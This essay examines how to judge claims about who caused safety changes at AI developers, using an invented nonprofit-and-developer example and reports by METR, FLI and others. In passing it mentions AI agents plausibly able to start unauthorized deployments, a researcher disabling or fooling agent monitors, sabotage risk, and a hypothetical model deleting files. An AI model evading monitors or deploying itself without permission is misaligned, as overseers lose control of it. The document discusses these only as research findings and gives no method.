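# Who gets credit for safety changes at AI companies: correcting for the incentives of outside groups and developers

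## What it means to say an outside group changed a developer's practice

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Outside safety groups are organizations that research, test or campaign on AI safety and are not owned by any AI developer. When a developer adopts a new safety measure, people on both sides tend to make attribution claims, which are statements about who or what caused the change. Funders rely on these claims to decide which groups to support, and researchers and journalists to work out which kinds of pressure have any effect. The claims are hard to check because the people who know most about a decision usually have a stake in how others see it.

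In an invented example, a nonprofit called Dunmore publishes a proposal in March that developers should test each new model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff start using it, wait four weeks for outside comment, and publish a summary of the results. In November, a developer called Kestle announces that it will test new models before internal use and publish a summary, but it does not include a waiting period. Dunmore's director writes to donors that Kestle has adopted Dunmore's proposal. Kestle's head of safety writes in a blog post that the rule grew out of years of internal work, and thanks dozens of outside experts for their feedback. Both could defend every sentence they wrote, but someone who read both accounts would still not know whether Dunmore made any difference.

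Dunmore's letter goes to donors who are choosing between several groups, and people considering working at Dunmore will also read it. Kestle's post has to serve customers, investors, regulators and potential recruits. An investor may like to hear that Kestle's managers thought of the rule themselves, while a regulator may prefer to hear that outsiders contributed to it.

### Involvement, influence, contribution and counterfactual effect

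Involvement means that an outside group took part by being consulted, running tests or reviewing a document. Influence means that the developer acted differently because of the group. Contribution is narrower and means that the group was one of several causes of a particular measure. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for people who evaluate aid programs, similarly defines contribution as the part an intervention plays "together with other interventions" in bringing about a result. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group.

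Dunmore can be involved in a rule change without influencing it. Suppose a Kestle manager sends Dunmore the draft rule in October, after the executives have approved it. Dunmore's staff return six pages of comments, but nobody acts on them and the rule stays the same.

An outside group can influence a developer without influencing the safety measure the developer adopts. Suppose the March proposal alarms Kestle's policy team, who spend April writing a rebuttal and working out what a four-week wait would cost. Dunmore has changed how people at Kestle spend their time. But in August a model deletes files during internal use, and the engineers who handle the incident draft the November rule without having read the proposal.

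The gap between contribution and counterfactual effect causes the most trouble. Suppose Dunmore's proposal did persuade Kestle's head of safety, who then pushed the rule through. Meanwhile, a large customer had written the same tests and the same published summary into a contract that took effect on the day of the announcement. The proposal was a cause of the decision as it actually happened, but Kestle would have had the same rule on the same day without it. John Mayne, the evaluator who developed contribution analysis, describes contributory causes as neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Impact Myths* gives an example from the philanthropy scholar Paul Brest, in which villagers are slowly pushing a boulder uphill, you join in, and the boulder reaches the top. The question is whether your help was essential, or even helpful.

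An outsider can influence a developer without being involved at all, so these are not steps that have to happen in order. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate how farm lobbies will react and shape their proposals accordingly, so that the lobbies get much of what they want with little visible effort. Similarly, Kestle could adopt its rule to head off a campaign that Dunmore has not yet started. Dunmore's influence would then be large even though a log of meetings between the two would be empty.

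Many evaluators would assess contribution without estimating the counterfactual. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012), in *Outcome Harvesting*, list searching for attribution rather than contribution as a common mistake, because an outsider is rarely the only reason for a change. On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* is by an evaluator who recalls making the same point in countless evaluations: "Attribution is a mirage." The disagreement is partly about the word, since OECD/IsDB define attribution as ascribing a causal link, which need not be the sole cause. But it is also about what evaluators should try to find out. Contribution analysis can support a claim that Dunmore's proposal was among the causes of Kestle's rule, but Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, accepts that it does not by itself show how important each cause was, and doubts that the question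 has a numerical answer. That is enough for a journalist deciding whether Dunmore deserves a mention, but not really for a funder. Even a rough and wide estimate of the counterfactual effect is more useful to a funder than a secure finding of contribution, because money spent on a change that would have happened anyway has bought nothing, however hard the grantee worked.

### The parts of an attribution claim

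A claim like "Kestle adopted our proposal" gives a skeptic very little to check. Wilson-Grau and Britt's method starts with a change that has already happened and works back to its causes. They want every claim to state who changed what, when and where, and how the outsider contributed. They print a draft entry that credits an advocacy group's 2008 report with inspiring a new women's fund in the United States. The evaluator's notes in the margin ask who created the fund, when, where exactly, and whether the group had done "something more active" than publish the report.

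For a safety measure at an AI company, the claim needs five parts:

- What changed. This has to be a practice that someone could observe. Wilson-Grau and Britt do not count greater awareness or commitment unless behavior changes with it, so "Kestle now takes internal use more seriously" would fail.
- At which developer. A claim about "the industry" is several claims, and some of them may be false.
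- On what date. November is when Kestle announced the rule. If engineers had been following it since February, Dunmore's March proposal cannot have caused it.
- Through which channel. Dür separates direct lobbying of decision-makers, campaigns aimed at public opinion, influence over who gets the decision-making jobs, and the structural power that businesses have because governments care where they invest. The first three carry over easily to Dunmore, which could brief Kestle's staff, campaign in the press, or see a former employee become Kestle's head of testing. The fourth fits Kestle's customers and investors better than it fits a nonprofit.
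- Compared with what alternative. The claim should state what Kestle would have done had Dunmore published nothing.

People leave out the last part, partly because of the order in which they ask the questions. An evaluator who starts from Dunmore's proposal and looks for its effects will tend to find some. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, recommends starting from the outcome and asking what might have contributed to it, then what lay behind each of those factors, and only then what the group in question did. At Kestle, an evaluator following this order would consider the August accident and the customer's contract before considering what Dunmore did.

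With all five parts filled in, Dunmore's claim might read: "In November Kestle began testing models for dangerous capabilities before internal use. Its head of safety took the idea from our March paper and proposed it to the executives in June. Otherwise Kestle would have kept testing only before public release until at least the following spring." This may well be wrong, but someone with access to the June papers could check it.

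### Causing, hastening, shaping and preserving a measure

What would have happened without an outside group matters because the group can make several kinds of difference. OECD/IsDB use "additionality" to mean what an intervention adds to what would have happened otherwise. The intervention can make something happen that otherwise wouldn't have, or make it happen sooner, on a larger scale, or at a higher quality.

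If Kestle would never have tested models before internal use, Dunmore caused the measure. If Kestle would have started in April anyway, Dunmore brought the measure forward by five months, and the effect is those five months of testing, which might cover two new models or none. A group can describe either effect to its donors in the same words. If Kestle would have tested in November anyway but kept the results to itself, Dunmore may have shaped the design. The missing four-week wait is also evidence about Dunmore's influence on the design, since it shows that Kestle's staff did not adopt the whole proposal.

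Keeping a measure in place is easier to overlook because nobody announces it. Suppose that two years later Kestle's executives want to drop the tests to save time before a launch, and Dunmore's objections stop them. Wilson-Grau and Britt observe that preventing something undesirable can be a significant outcome but is awkward to describe as a change, and Hopkins also counts the absence of change as a possible outcome. Preserving a measure can matter a good deal. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, two political analysts writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, contrast US airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. A funder who counted only the passage of each law would have scored them equally.

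The effect can also be negative. Kestle's engineers might have drafted a stricter rule, but their executives chose Dunmore's milder one because it came from a respected outsider. Dunmore would then have contributed to the rule and made it worse. Groups that report on themselves seldom mention such outcomes.

### How each party can misstate the outsider's role

It would be convenient if outside groups always claimed too much and developers always admitted too little. Either party can err in either direction.

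| | Overstates the outsider's role | Understates the outsider's role |
|---|---|---|
| Outside group | Dunmore tells donors that Kestle adopted its proposal, though Kestle's engineers had already drafted the rule | Dunmore keeps quiet about private advice that Kestle followed, to protect its access |
| Developer | Kestle thanks dozens of experts whose comments changed nothing, so that the rule looks well vetted (a legitimacy claim) | Kestle presents the rule as its own idea and leaves out the paper its staff worked from (a homegrown account) |

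Research on lobbying and advocacy supports most of this. Teles and Schmitt write that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance." The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Four Tools for Assessing Grantee Contribution to Advocacy Efforts* notes that competition for grants can make advocates reluctant to name the allies who helped them. Dür finds that a group may also play down its influence so that opponents do not organize against it. Hopkins reports that some decision-makers are "loath to credit outsider influence" when they explain why they made a change. This literature, which is mostly about governments, gives the least support to the idea that developers overstate, but a company that wants the public to trust its safety work has a clear motive to do so.

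An account can be wrong without anyone lying. Dür lists ordinary failures of memory, such as reading present knowledge back into the past and making a story out of unconnected events. Kestle's head of safety may have forgotten where the idea came from.

Taking the midpoint of the two accounts works only if their errors run in opposite directions and are about the same size. Suppose Dunmore brought the rule forward by two months, but its letter implies a year and Kestle's post implies no effect. The midpoint is six months, three times the true figure. The problem is worse when both parties err in the same direction. If Dunmore wants donors and Kestle wants credibility, both will describe a close and fruitful partnership, and their agreement will look like corroboration. If Dunmore is protecting its access and Kestle its reputation for original work, both will leave out Dunmore's role.

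The two accounts may not be about the same thing. Kestle's blog post exaggerates involvement (the dozens of experts) and plays down influence (the years of internal work) within a few lines. Dunmore's letter is only about influence. A statement about who attended a meeting can't be averaged with one about why the executives voted as they did. Combining the accounts instead requires judging what each party would have said under each version of events.

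### Statements against interest

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests can deserve more trust than others from the same speaker. US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that someone offers as proof of what they assert. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. New Jersey's version, as the New Jersey Courts set it out, also covers statements against "social interest," which is closer to the reputational harm that matters for Dunmore and Kestle.

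Dunmore's director would tell donors that the proposal worked whether or not it had, so the letter is weak evidence that it did. If the director instead tells a donor that Kestle already had a draft when the paper came out, Dunmore might lose a grant, so the director most likely says it because they believe it. The same goes for a Kestle engineer who says that nobody there had considered testing before internal use until they read Dunmore's paper. Both statements go against the speaker's interest, which is evidence only that the speaker is sincere. A sincere speaker can still be wrong, as an engineer who joined in October might be about what happened in March.

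Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest depends on the setting. An evidence text on the legal database vLex gives the example of someone who admits to owing $500. That usually goes against the speaker's interest, but not if the other side is demanding $1,000. Similarly, Dunmore's director, accused of claiming sole credit, might concede that other groups helped a little, which serves the director's interest if it concedes less than the critics claim. Crediting Dunmore hurts Kestle with investors who prize original work, but it may help with a regulator who has asked what outside scrutiny the company accepts.

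An honest admission also doesn't make the statements around it more credible. The Supreme Court held this about the self-damaging parts of a confession in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), and remarked that mixing falsehood with truth is among the most effective ways to lie. So if Kestle's head of safety admits that the company was slow to test models before internal use, and adds that the eventual rule was entirely its own idea, the admission is good evidence of the delay but no evidence of who thought of the rule.

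## How outside safety groups describe their own influence

Outside safety groups usually describe their influence to people who can help them, such as donors who can renew a grant, candidates who can accept a job, and officials who can ask for advice. But the developer a group hopes to influence again may also read the text and be annoyed by claims that please donors.

### Reasons to claim too much

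The most obvious reason for outside safety groups to overstate their influence is money. Dunmore, the invented nonprofit whose March proposal may have led to Kestle's testing rule, competes for grants with other groups that could point to the same rule. If it writes "Kestle adopted our proposal," the claim would take weeks to check, and a donor with thirty applications to read won't call Kestle's engineers about each one. Dunmore would probably raise less money by writing "We may have brought the rule forward by two months," though that might be closer to the truth.

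Dunmore's other audiences also give it reason to claim influence. An engineer who could earn far more at Kestle will want to hear that Dunmore changes things. An official deciding whom to consult will prefer a group that companies listen to, so a reputation for influence can bring some real influence. Dunmore's staff, after a year of work on the proposal, would like to believe that it mattered. Groups often write for all of these people at once. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, Ben Garfinkel, the research institute's director, thanks donors, collaborators and staff in a single sentence.

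A group can also mislead by choosing which true stories to tell. *Success Stories*, a page by the Washington advocacy group ARI, places ARI "at the center of this fight" over a 2025 US law against sexual deepfakes. Readers will expect only successes from that title, but successes alone don't show how much influence a group had. Suppose a safety group pressed six developers to test models before internal use, two of them did, and the group told donors only about those two. If one of three developers that the group never contacted adopted the same rule, then a third of developers adopted it with or without contact, and the two successes give little reason to think that the group had any effect.

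Donors are even less likely to hear about harm. If Dunmore's campaign made Kestle's lawyers so wary that Kestle stopped publishing test results, the people best placed to tell donors would also have the most to lose by telling them.

Some overclaiming is sincere. A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests, without offering data, that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. If so, almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. The hypothesis fits a group like Dunmore, whose staff see every email they sent to Kestle but almost none of what Kestle's engineers, customers and lawyers wrote to each other.

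### Reasons to claim too little

Groups that test models for developers often work under confidentiality agreements. If Dunmore finds a flaw in Kestle's monitoring and Kestle fixes it, such an agreement may prevent Dunmore from mentioning either the flaw or the fix.

Even without an agreement, Dunmore may keep quiet to be invited back. In *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Akash argues that people around AI safety have had weaker cultural and economic incentives to criticize developers openly than to stay silent or say something vaguely positive. The same reasoning applies to credit, because a group that takes credit for a repair has to describe what was broken.

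A group may also fear looking captured by the company it advises. If Dunmore announces that it helped write Kestle's rule, critics can reasonably ask whether Dunmore should be assessing the rule afterwards. Dunmore's ally inside Kestle may also find it easier to get the rule past the executives by presenting it as Kestle's own idea, and Dunmore then has to keep quiet about its role even after the rule passes.

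These reasons matter most to groups that work closely with developers. A group that campaigns from outside has less access to lose, though it may want to let a company give in without embarrassment.

### METR's reports to its donors

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies it assesses give it access to models and a large quantity of free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. So it has reasons to impress its donors and to avoid embarrassing the developers.

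METR's *Progress Report* (2025), one of a series published every few months, covers September to November of that year and opens with three areas of work and a request for money. METR writes that each area could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. It adds that each "will feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking." METR made this forecast about developers' behavior while asking for funds.

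On the same pages, METR mentions its review of a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and then quotes Anthropic as a testimonial. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's own models was very low, and Anthropic released METR's review together with it. Anthropic therefore had its own reasons to present METR as worth listening to, which weakens the testimonial. A developer's praise helps a donor only to the extent that it identifies something the developer did differently.

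Most of what METR reported about developers that autumn described its work rather than the results. It had "continued to support AI companies" in developing their frontier safety policies, which are developers' published plans for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Its staff had also contributed to two standards for evaluations. METR didn't name any company that had changed a policy or identify any clause that had changed. The clearest effect in the document is on a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already used a METR dataset to test how well automated monitors detect bad behavior by models. The institute is also one of METR's funders, but readers can check this claim because it names the dataset and who used it.

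The strongest superlatives are in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. It mainly covers the Frontier Risk Report, METR's study of whether AI agents inside four developers could start running without permission. The *Progress Report* calls this study "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and twice describes METR's access to models and information as unprecedented or unique. METR calls the same study "a pilot assessment" on its own donation page, *Why donate?*, and "the most comprehensive assessment of misalignment risk at frontier AI companies" on a third-party donation site.

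These descriptions could all be true. If nobody had done a study of this kind before, a pilot could easily be the most rigorous to date. But the superlatives compare METR's study with other studies. A donor needs to know what developers do differently because of the study, and the June report has hardly anything about that. The report also contains no explicit request for money, though METR refers to "the work you are supporting" and credits generous donors for its hiring.

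METR seems to praise its work and hope readers will infer the effect, but it also omits some evidence of its influence. It told its donors in June that one of its researchers had worked inside Anthropic and had disabled or fooled the monitors on its AI agents with modest effort. It did not say whether Anthropic had repaired anything. A commentary on a later Anthropic document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities and that some now have patches. The patches may have come too late for the June report, and Anthropic's engineers might have found the same weaknesses anyway. Still, getting a developer to repair a weakness is about as concrete an effect as a group like METR can hope for, and donors who read only the June report would not have learned about any repairs.

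The June report lists, in a single line, METR's review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research. METR in fact wrote two reviews, one of the text as it stood on April 27, 2026, and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both, with an appendix on the differences. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of another Anthropic report. Paired drafts like these are useful for supporting an attribution claim because anyone with both versions can see what changed.

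Outside groups' accounts of their influence don't settle who deserves credit. A change that follows a reviewer's comments may have other causes, and a better argument in a document doesn't by itself make a developer's practices safer. Some of METR's objections also remained. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that Anthropic still missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

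METR leaves its best evidence of influence out of its donor reports, for reasons that aren't clear from the reports. It may have wanted to be discreet, lacked space, or thought of its product as research. A blanket discount for self-promotion would therefore be a mistake. The adjectives need discounting, but the reports contain almost no claims about METR's effect on developers, and the true effect could be larger than a donor would guess from the text.

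METR does report some failures. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR told donors that the method behind its well-known randomized trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers was "now unreliable," partly because some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. It added that its tests of how long a task AI agents can complete were nearly too easy for the newest models, and linked to a correction of a modeling error. Such problems are awkward to admit to donors, so reporting them makes METR's research claims more believable. But they are all failures of measurement. METR does not list any recommendation that a developer ignored or proposed evaluation that a company turned down, though any group that deals with several developers must have some.

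METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August names thirteen outlets that had covered its work, including Reuters and The Economist. The coverage is evidence of METR's reach and might put pressure on developers, but METR doesn't link that pressure to any decision.

### METR's corrections and admissions

METR has sometimes played down its own influence. In a 2024 forum post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called its early work on those models informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation and no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions.

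METR was saying that it had been involved but that nobody had promised it any influence. The word "formal" leaves open the possibility that a manager may have acted on the results anyway. Part of METR's account can be checked against OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, which METR quotes. According to that documentation, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released.

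The post is mostly a statement against interest, because officials and donors would value an auditor more highly than a group running pilots. But declining the title of auditor also protects METR from blame if a model it tested later causes harm, and from accusations that it lent its name to a company's publicity. METR says it never intended to make the claim it was correcting. An exaggerated account of a group's role can spread without the group having started it, so a skeptic should find out who first made a claim before holding it against the group.

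The second admission concerns the study that METR warmly promoted in June, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a note to the report, METR writes that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the work. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its nonpublic information, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

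METR then writes, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations," and calls the study an excellent step toward a model that others could repeat. This defense has some merit. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and its central finding, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments, is not one METR would have chosen to please them. Dropping a claim that you can't defend is also ordinary good practice.

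If METR removed a weak claim against a company but kept an equally weak one in its favor, the report would lean toward the companies even though every sentence in it was sound. Readers can't check whether this happened, because they don't know what METR removed. One reader who commented below the note was harsher, concluding that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

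The admission reflects badly on METR, so it is good evidence that relationships shaped the process, but it doesn't make METR's defense of its conclusions more credible. It also bears on how METR describes its own influence, though METR doesn't make that connection. A group that holds back unflattering claims about a company will probably hesitate to write that the company fixed a serious fault only because the group found it. And because companies could withdraw silently, METR could not easily have told its donors about the failure if one had withdrawn.

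The June report to donors mentioned none of this. In it, METR wrote that its access had let it reach a conclusion about risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects." That may well be true of caveats about evidence, but readers had to follow a link to the study to find the caveats about process.

### Groups that rate and campaign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside reviewers gives AI companies letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, and that the reviewers found four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, nevertheless told Axios that the survey behind the index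 was "already having an impact in internal discussions," and pointed out that more than half of the companies had filled it in, after almost no interest at first.

Tegmark named no company or decision, and a discussion isn't a change in practice. The participation figure is firmer, but less impressive than it sounds. Five of nine companies answered in July 2026, the same number as seven months earlier and a slightly smaller share. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the previous edition, had already announced five participants out of eight as "a win for transparency."

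FLI can fairly claim some effect on disclosure, since some of what companies wrote in response to its survey was new to the public. It is much harder to show that the survey led to safer practices. Answering a questionnaire takes a large company little effort and may improve its grade, because the index scores companies partly on how much they share. Given the retreat from pause commitments, the index's own findings don't support Tegmark's claim. They don't refute it either, because companies might have retreated further without the index.

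The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has at least once given others credit for a change. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so only after media reports about the policy's restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, is more restrained and describes its influence as an aim. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that SaferAI scores developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, with zero for any principle a framework does not mention. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, SaferAI says its objective is to make frontier AI safer through better risk management. A TIME article copied on the Longterm Wiki likewise reports that SaferAI and FLI hope their ratings will push companies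 to improve, which is a problem only if a funder mistakes that hope for a result.

The Midas Project campaigns in public for AI companies to regulate themselves more strictly, and it refuses money from companies in the industries it monitors. Its donor page mostly lists what it does: monitoring companies, countering their propaganda and raising awareness. Its publicity is about other people's failures, such as a press release saying that AI companies had fallen short of safety promises that sixteen of them made to the British and South Korean governments in 2024 (The Midas Project, 2025). A watchdog in this position has an incentive not to claim that it has reformed companies, because its case for funding rests on their bad behavior.

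The Midas Project's first campaign is a better model for groups that want to claim influence later. It called on Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy based on evaluations, and complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about safety. The group stated its target and demand publicly before anyone knew the outcome, so it could not afterwards redefine success as greater awareness. If Cognition published no policy, the campaign would clearly have failed, though a published policy would not prove that the campaign caused it.

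### A scorecard that reported little attention

Groups rarely say that they have had little influence. The closest to an exception here is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), which announced a website that scored developers on safety. Stein-Perlman described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me." When a reader asked how the site was meant to change anything, Stein-Perlman replied that the original goal had involved getting attention, that weeks before the launch it had become clear the site was "not on track to get attention," and that the launch was largely a way to get feedback on whether to continue. Stein-Perlman thought that even a thousand times as much public attention would still be little.

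This statement works against the interests of the speaker, who was looking for collaborators and an institution to host the project. It is also easier to say without donors to reassure or colleagues to encourage. It is a judgment about publicity, made at launch, and a scorecard that the public ignores could still affect a developer if a few of the right employees read it. Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* without claiming any effect on companies, and admitted to not feeling great about the numbers.

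Funders should be careful about what they conclude from such candor, because if they reward only groups that report success, the only groups that report honestly will be those that don't need the money.

### Questions to ask of an impact statement

- **Which decision does the group say it changed?** "Supported companies" and "had an impact in internal discussions" do not answer this. A company, a date and a practice do.
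- **What does the group want from the reader?** A forecast of influence that sits next to a request for $5 million needs more support than the same forecast in a research paper.
- **Who else vouches for the claim, and what do they gain?** A developer that released a group's review with its own report is not a disinterested referee.
- **What does the superlative compare?** The most rigorous assessment to date may have changed nothing, and a modest one may have closed a serious hole.
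- **What is the group unable or unwilling to disclose?** For a testing partner bound by confidentiality, silence about effects is weak evidence that there were none. For a campaigner that publishes its demands, silence about the outcome is more telling.
- **Did anything get worse?** The group should be able to say whether a company became more secretive, or settled for a weaker measure, after the group got involved.
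- **What did the group try that failed?** Ask for the full list of developers it approached, what it asked of each, and what each one did. Such records are possible. In World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap*, an organization that ranks companies on their social impact reports how responsive individual companies were when a coalition of investors pressed them about ethical AI. A group that can name only its successes either keeps no such list or prefers not to show it.

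## How developers describe where a safety measure came from

Kestle's head of safety attributed the testing rule to years of internal work and did not name Dunmore. Some accounts that credit only internal work leave out an outside source, but others are true.

### Reasons to leave outsiders out

A developer that leaves a name out has no reason to explain why, so outsiders have to infer its motives from what it stood to gain. The most obvious gain is a reputation for leadership. Delaney, Guest and Williams argued in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that a company with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract talent and customers. They gave this as a reason for companies to do safety research, but a similar incentive applies to claiming other people's ideas. A rule that Kestle and a rival both took from the same nonprofit gives an engineer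 little help in choosing between them, but if the engineer believes Kestle thought of it first, they may expect Kestle to have the next good idea too.

Giving credit might also attract more campaigns. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists are most likely to target companies that have been either most receptive or most resistant to them, and least likely to target those in between. Managers at Kestle who believed this would want to adopt a good rule without the company becoming known for giving in, and naming Dunmore would show other campaigners that Kestle can be pressured into changes.

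Kestle's lawyers would have a different worry. If Kestle writes that Dunmore convinced it in March that untested models were dangerous to use internally, anyone who lost work when a model deleted files in August can ask why Kestle waited until November. It is a guess that lawyers cut acknowledgements for this reason, but they do have grounds to read safety documents closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that under SB-53, a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law covers a company's promises, not its acknowledgements, but a lawyer who is already cutting loosely worded promises may cut a loosely worded acknowledgement too.

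Kestle may also want to control what people expect of the rule. Dunmore proposed testing, a four-week wait and a published summary, and Kestle dropped the wait. Crediting Dunmore would show that Kestle adopted only two of the three parts, and reporters would call Dunmore to ask about the wait. If Kestle presents the rule as its own, those two parts look like a complete rule.

Developers' names for their policies may have a similar effect, whether or not anyone intends it. OpenAI calls its frontier safety policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Such policies typically cover many of the same topics, but a reader who knew only the names could take them for three separate inventions.

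### How a homegrown account can be honest

Kestle's engineers may have thought of the rule themselves, since testing something dangerous before using it is a familiar idea. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve developers' frameworks, adapted their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If Dunmore and Kestle had both borrowed from aviation, their rules would match without either having copied the other. Dunmore's claim would be much stronger if the rules had also matched on an arbitrary detail, such as a wait of exactly four weeks.

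People also absorb ideas without keeping a record. A Kestle engineer might hear about Dunmore's proposal over lunch at a conference in April and suggest it in September, sincerely believing it was their own. Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi (2019), in *Firm Strategic Behavior and the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations*, measured how much of this learning goes unrecorded in patents. They compared survey answers about 12,619 inventions for which companies had sought European patents with the earlier patents each invention cited. In the survey, inventors rated how much they had drawn on customers, users, suppliers, competitors, and consultants or contract researchers. Inventors who had collaborated with another company under a written contract reported drawing more on outside knowledge, but their patents did not cite more of other companies' work. The same was true of inventors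 who had learned a lot at technical conferences.

Only 13 percent of the inventors said they had used none of the five sources, so a company that claims it had no outside help is claiming something fairly unusual, at least by the standards of patented inventions. But the survey was mostly about commercial partners, and a company may find it easier to ignore a nonprofit with a policy proposal than a customer.

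New employees also bring ideas with them. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* quotes Brayden King, a Northwestern University management scholar who studies how activists influence companies. King says that a company writing its first social responsibility report has to hire people with expertise it lacks, and that "in many cases they're bringing in former activists." If the main author of Dunmore's proposal joined Kestle in May and suggested the rule in June, Kestle could truthfully say that an employee came up with it. Hiring may at least be easier to trace than a conversation. In Corsino and colleagues' data, patents by inventors who had recently moved from another company cited more outside work, by about 10 percent of the average.

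Outside influence can also come long before the measure itself. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted more often were more likely to create a board committee on social responsibility or publish a social responsibility report. Companies that had taken these steps then became more receptive to activist shareholders' proposals. One of their examples is Nike, which activists had accused for decades of using sweatshop labor. In 2001 it began issuing an annual responsibility report and set up a board committee with four independent directors. If that committee later drafted a labor rule, Nike's records would show a purely internal origin, though the committee might not have existed without the activists' campaigns.

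This makes "years of internal work" hard to interpret. Kestle's safety team might exist because of a campaign that everyone has forgotten. But committees and reports of this kind were becoming more common among large companies throughout the period, and some companies would have adopted them without any pressure. So an outside group claims too much if it takes credit for everything a safety team does because it once called for one.

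Sometimes a developer leaves out where a safety measure came from simply because space is short. A 600-word launch post has to explain what the rule is and when it starts, and most readers don't care who thought of it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may leave some safety research unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper. Tracing the history of an idea is even more tedious, and Kestle doesn't promote people for doing it.

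### How companies answer campaigns in public

Research on boycotts offers some quantitative evidence that companies avoid discussing their critics. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 cases in which activists announced a boycott of a publicly traded US company between 1990 and 2005. They paired each target with a company that was not being boycotted at the time but had a similar size, reputation and record of publicizing good works. They counted press releases on topics such as disaster relief, education and the environment in the six months before and after each boycott announcement.

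The average target went from about 2.4 such releases to 3.4, while the comparison companies fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of releases. None of the releases that followed a boycott announcement mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that a direct reply would lend credibility to the activists' complaints, so companies try to dilute the bad publicity instead. This motive is inferred, but the comparison group makes it unlikely that the increase was just part of a general trend toward publicizing good works.

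The releases in the study were about other good deeds, not the changes the boycotters had demanded, so the study doesn't show that companies hide the reason when they give in. The closest parallel at an AI developer would be announcing grants for safety research in the weeks after a campaign against its testing. The campaign might well have influenced the timing of the grants, even though the company hadn't made the changes the campaigners asked for.

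Public pressure also leaves evidence. The civilresistance.info page *Brayden King* summarizes a study by King that found boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted considerable media attention, especially if the company already had a damaged reputation and falling sales. A company in that position can say it planned the change all along, but anyone can check that claim against the news coverage. The claim is easier to sustain after private pressure, such as a confidential test report or a call to an executive, which is how some outside safety groups do much of their work.

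According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has also suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" than to respond, because so many campaigns are competing for attention. A developer that followed this advice and quietly adopted the measure a year later could more believably say it was the company's own idea, because other events since the campaign could explain the change.

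Boycotters and the companies they target are opponents, and many of those companies sold ordinary consumer goods. A group like METR tests models with the developers' cooperation, and a developer may gain more from naming it than from leaving it out. The boycott research is therefore a better guide to how companies treat The Midas Project than to how they treat METR.

### Missing citations in patents

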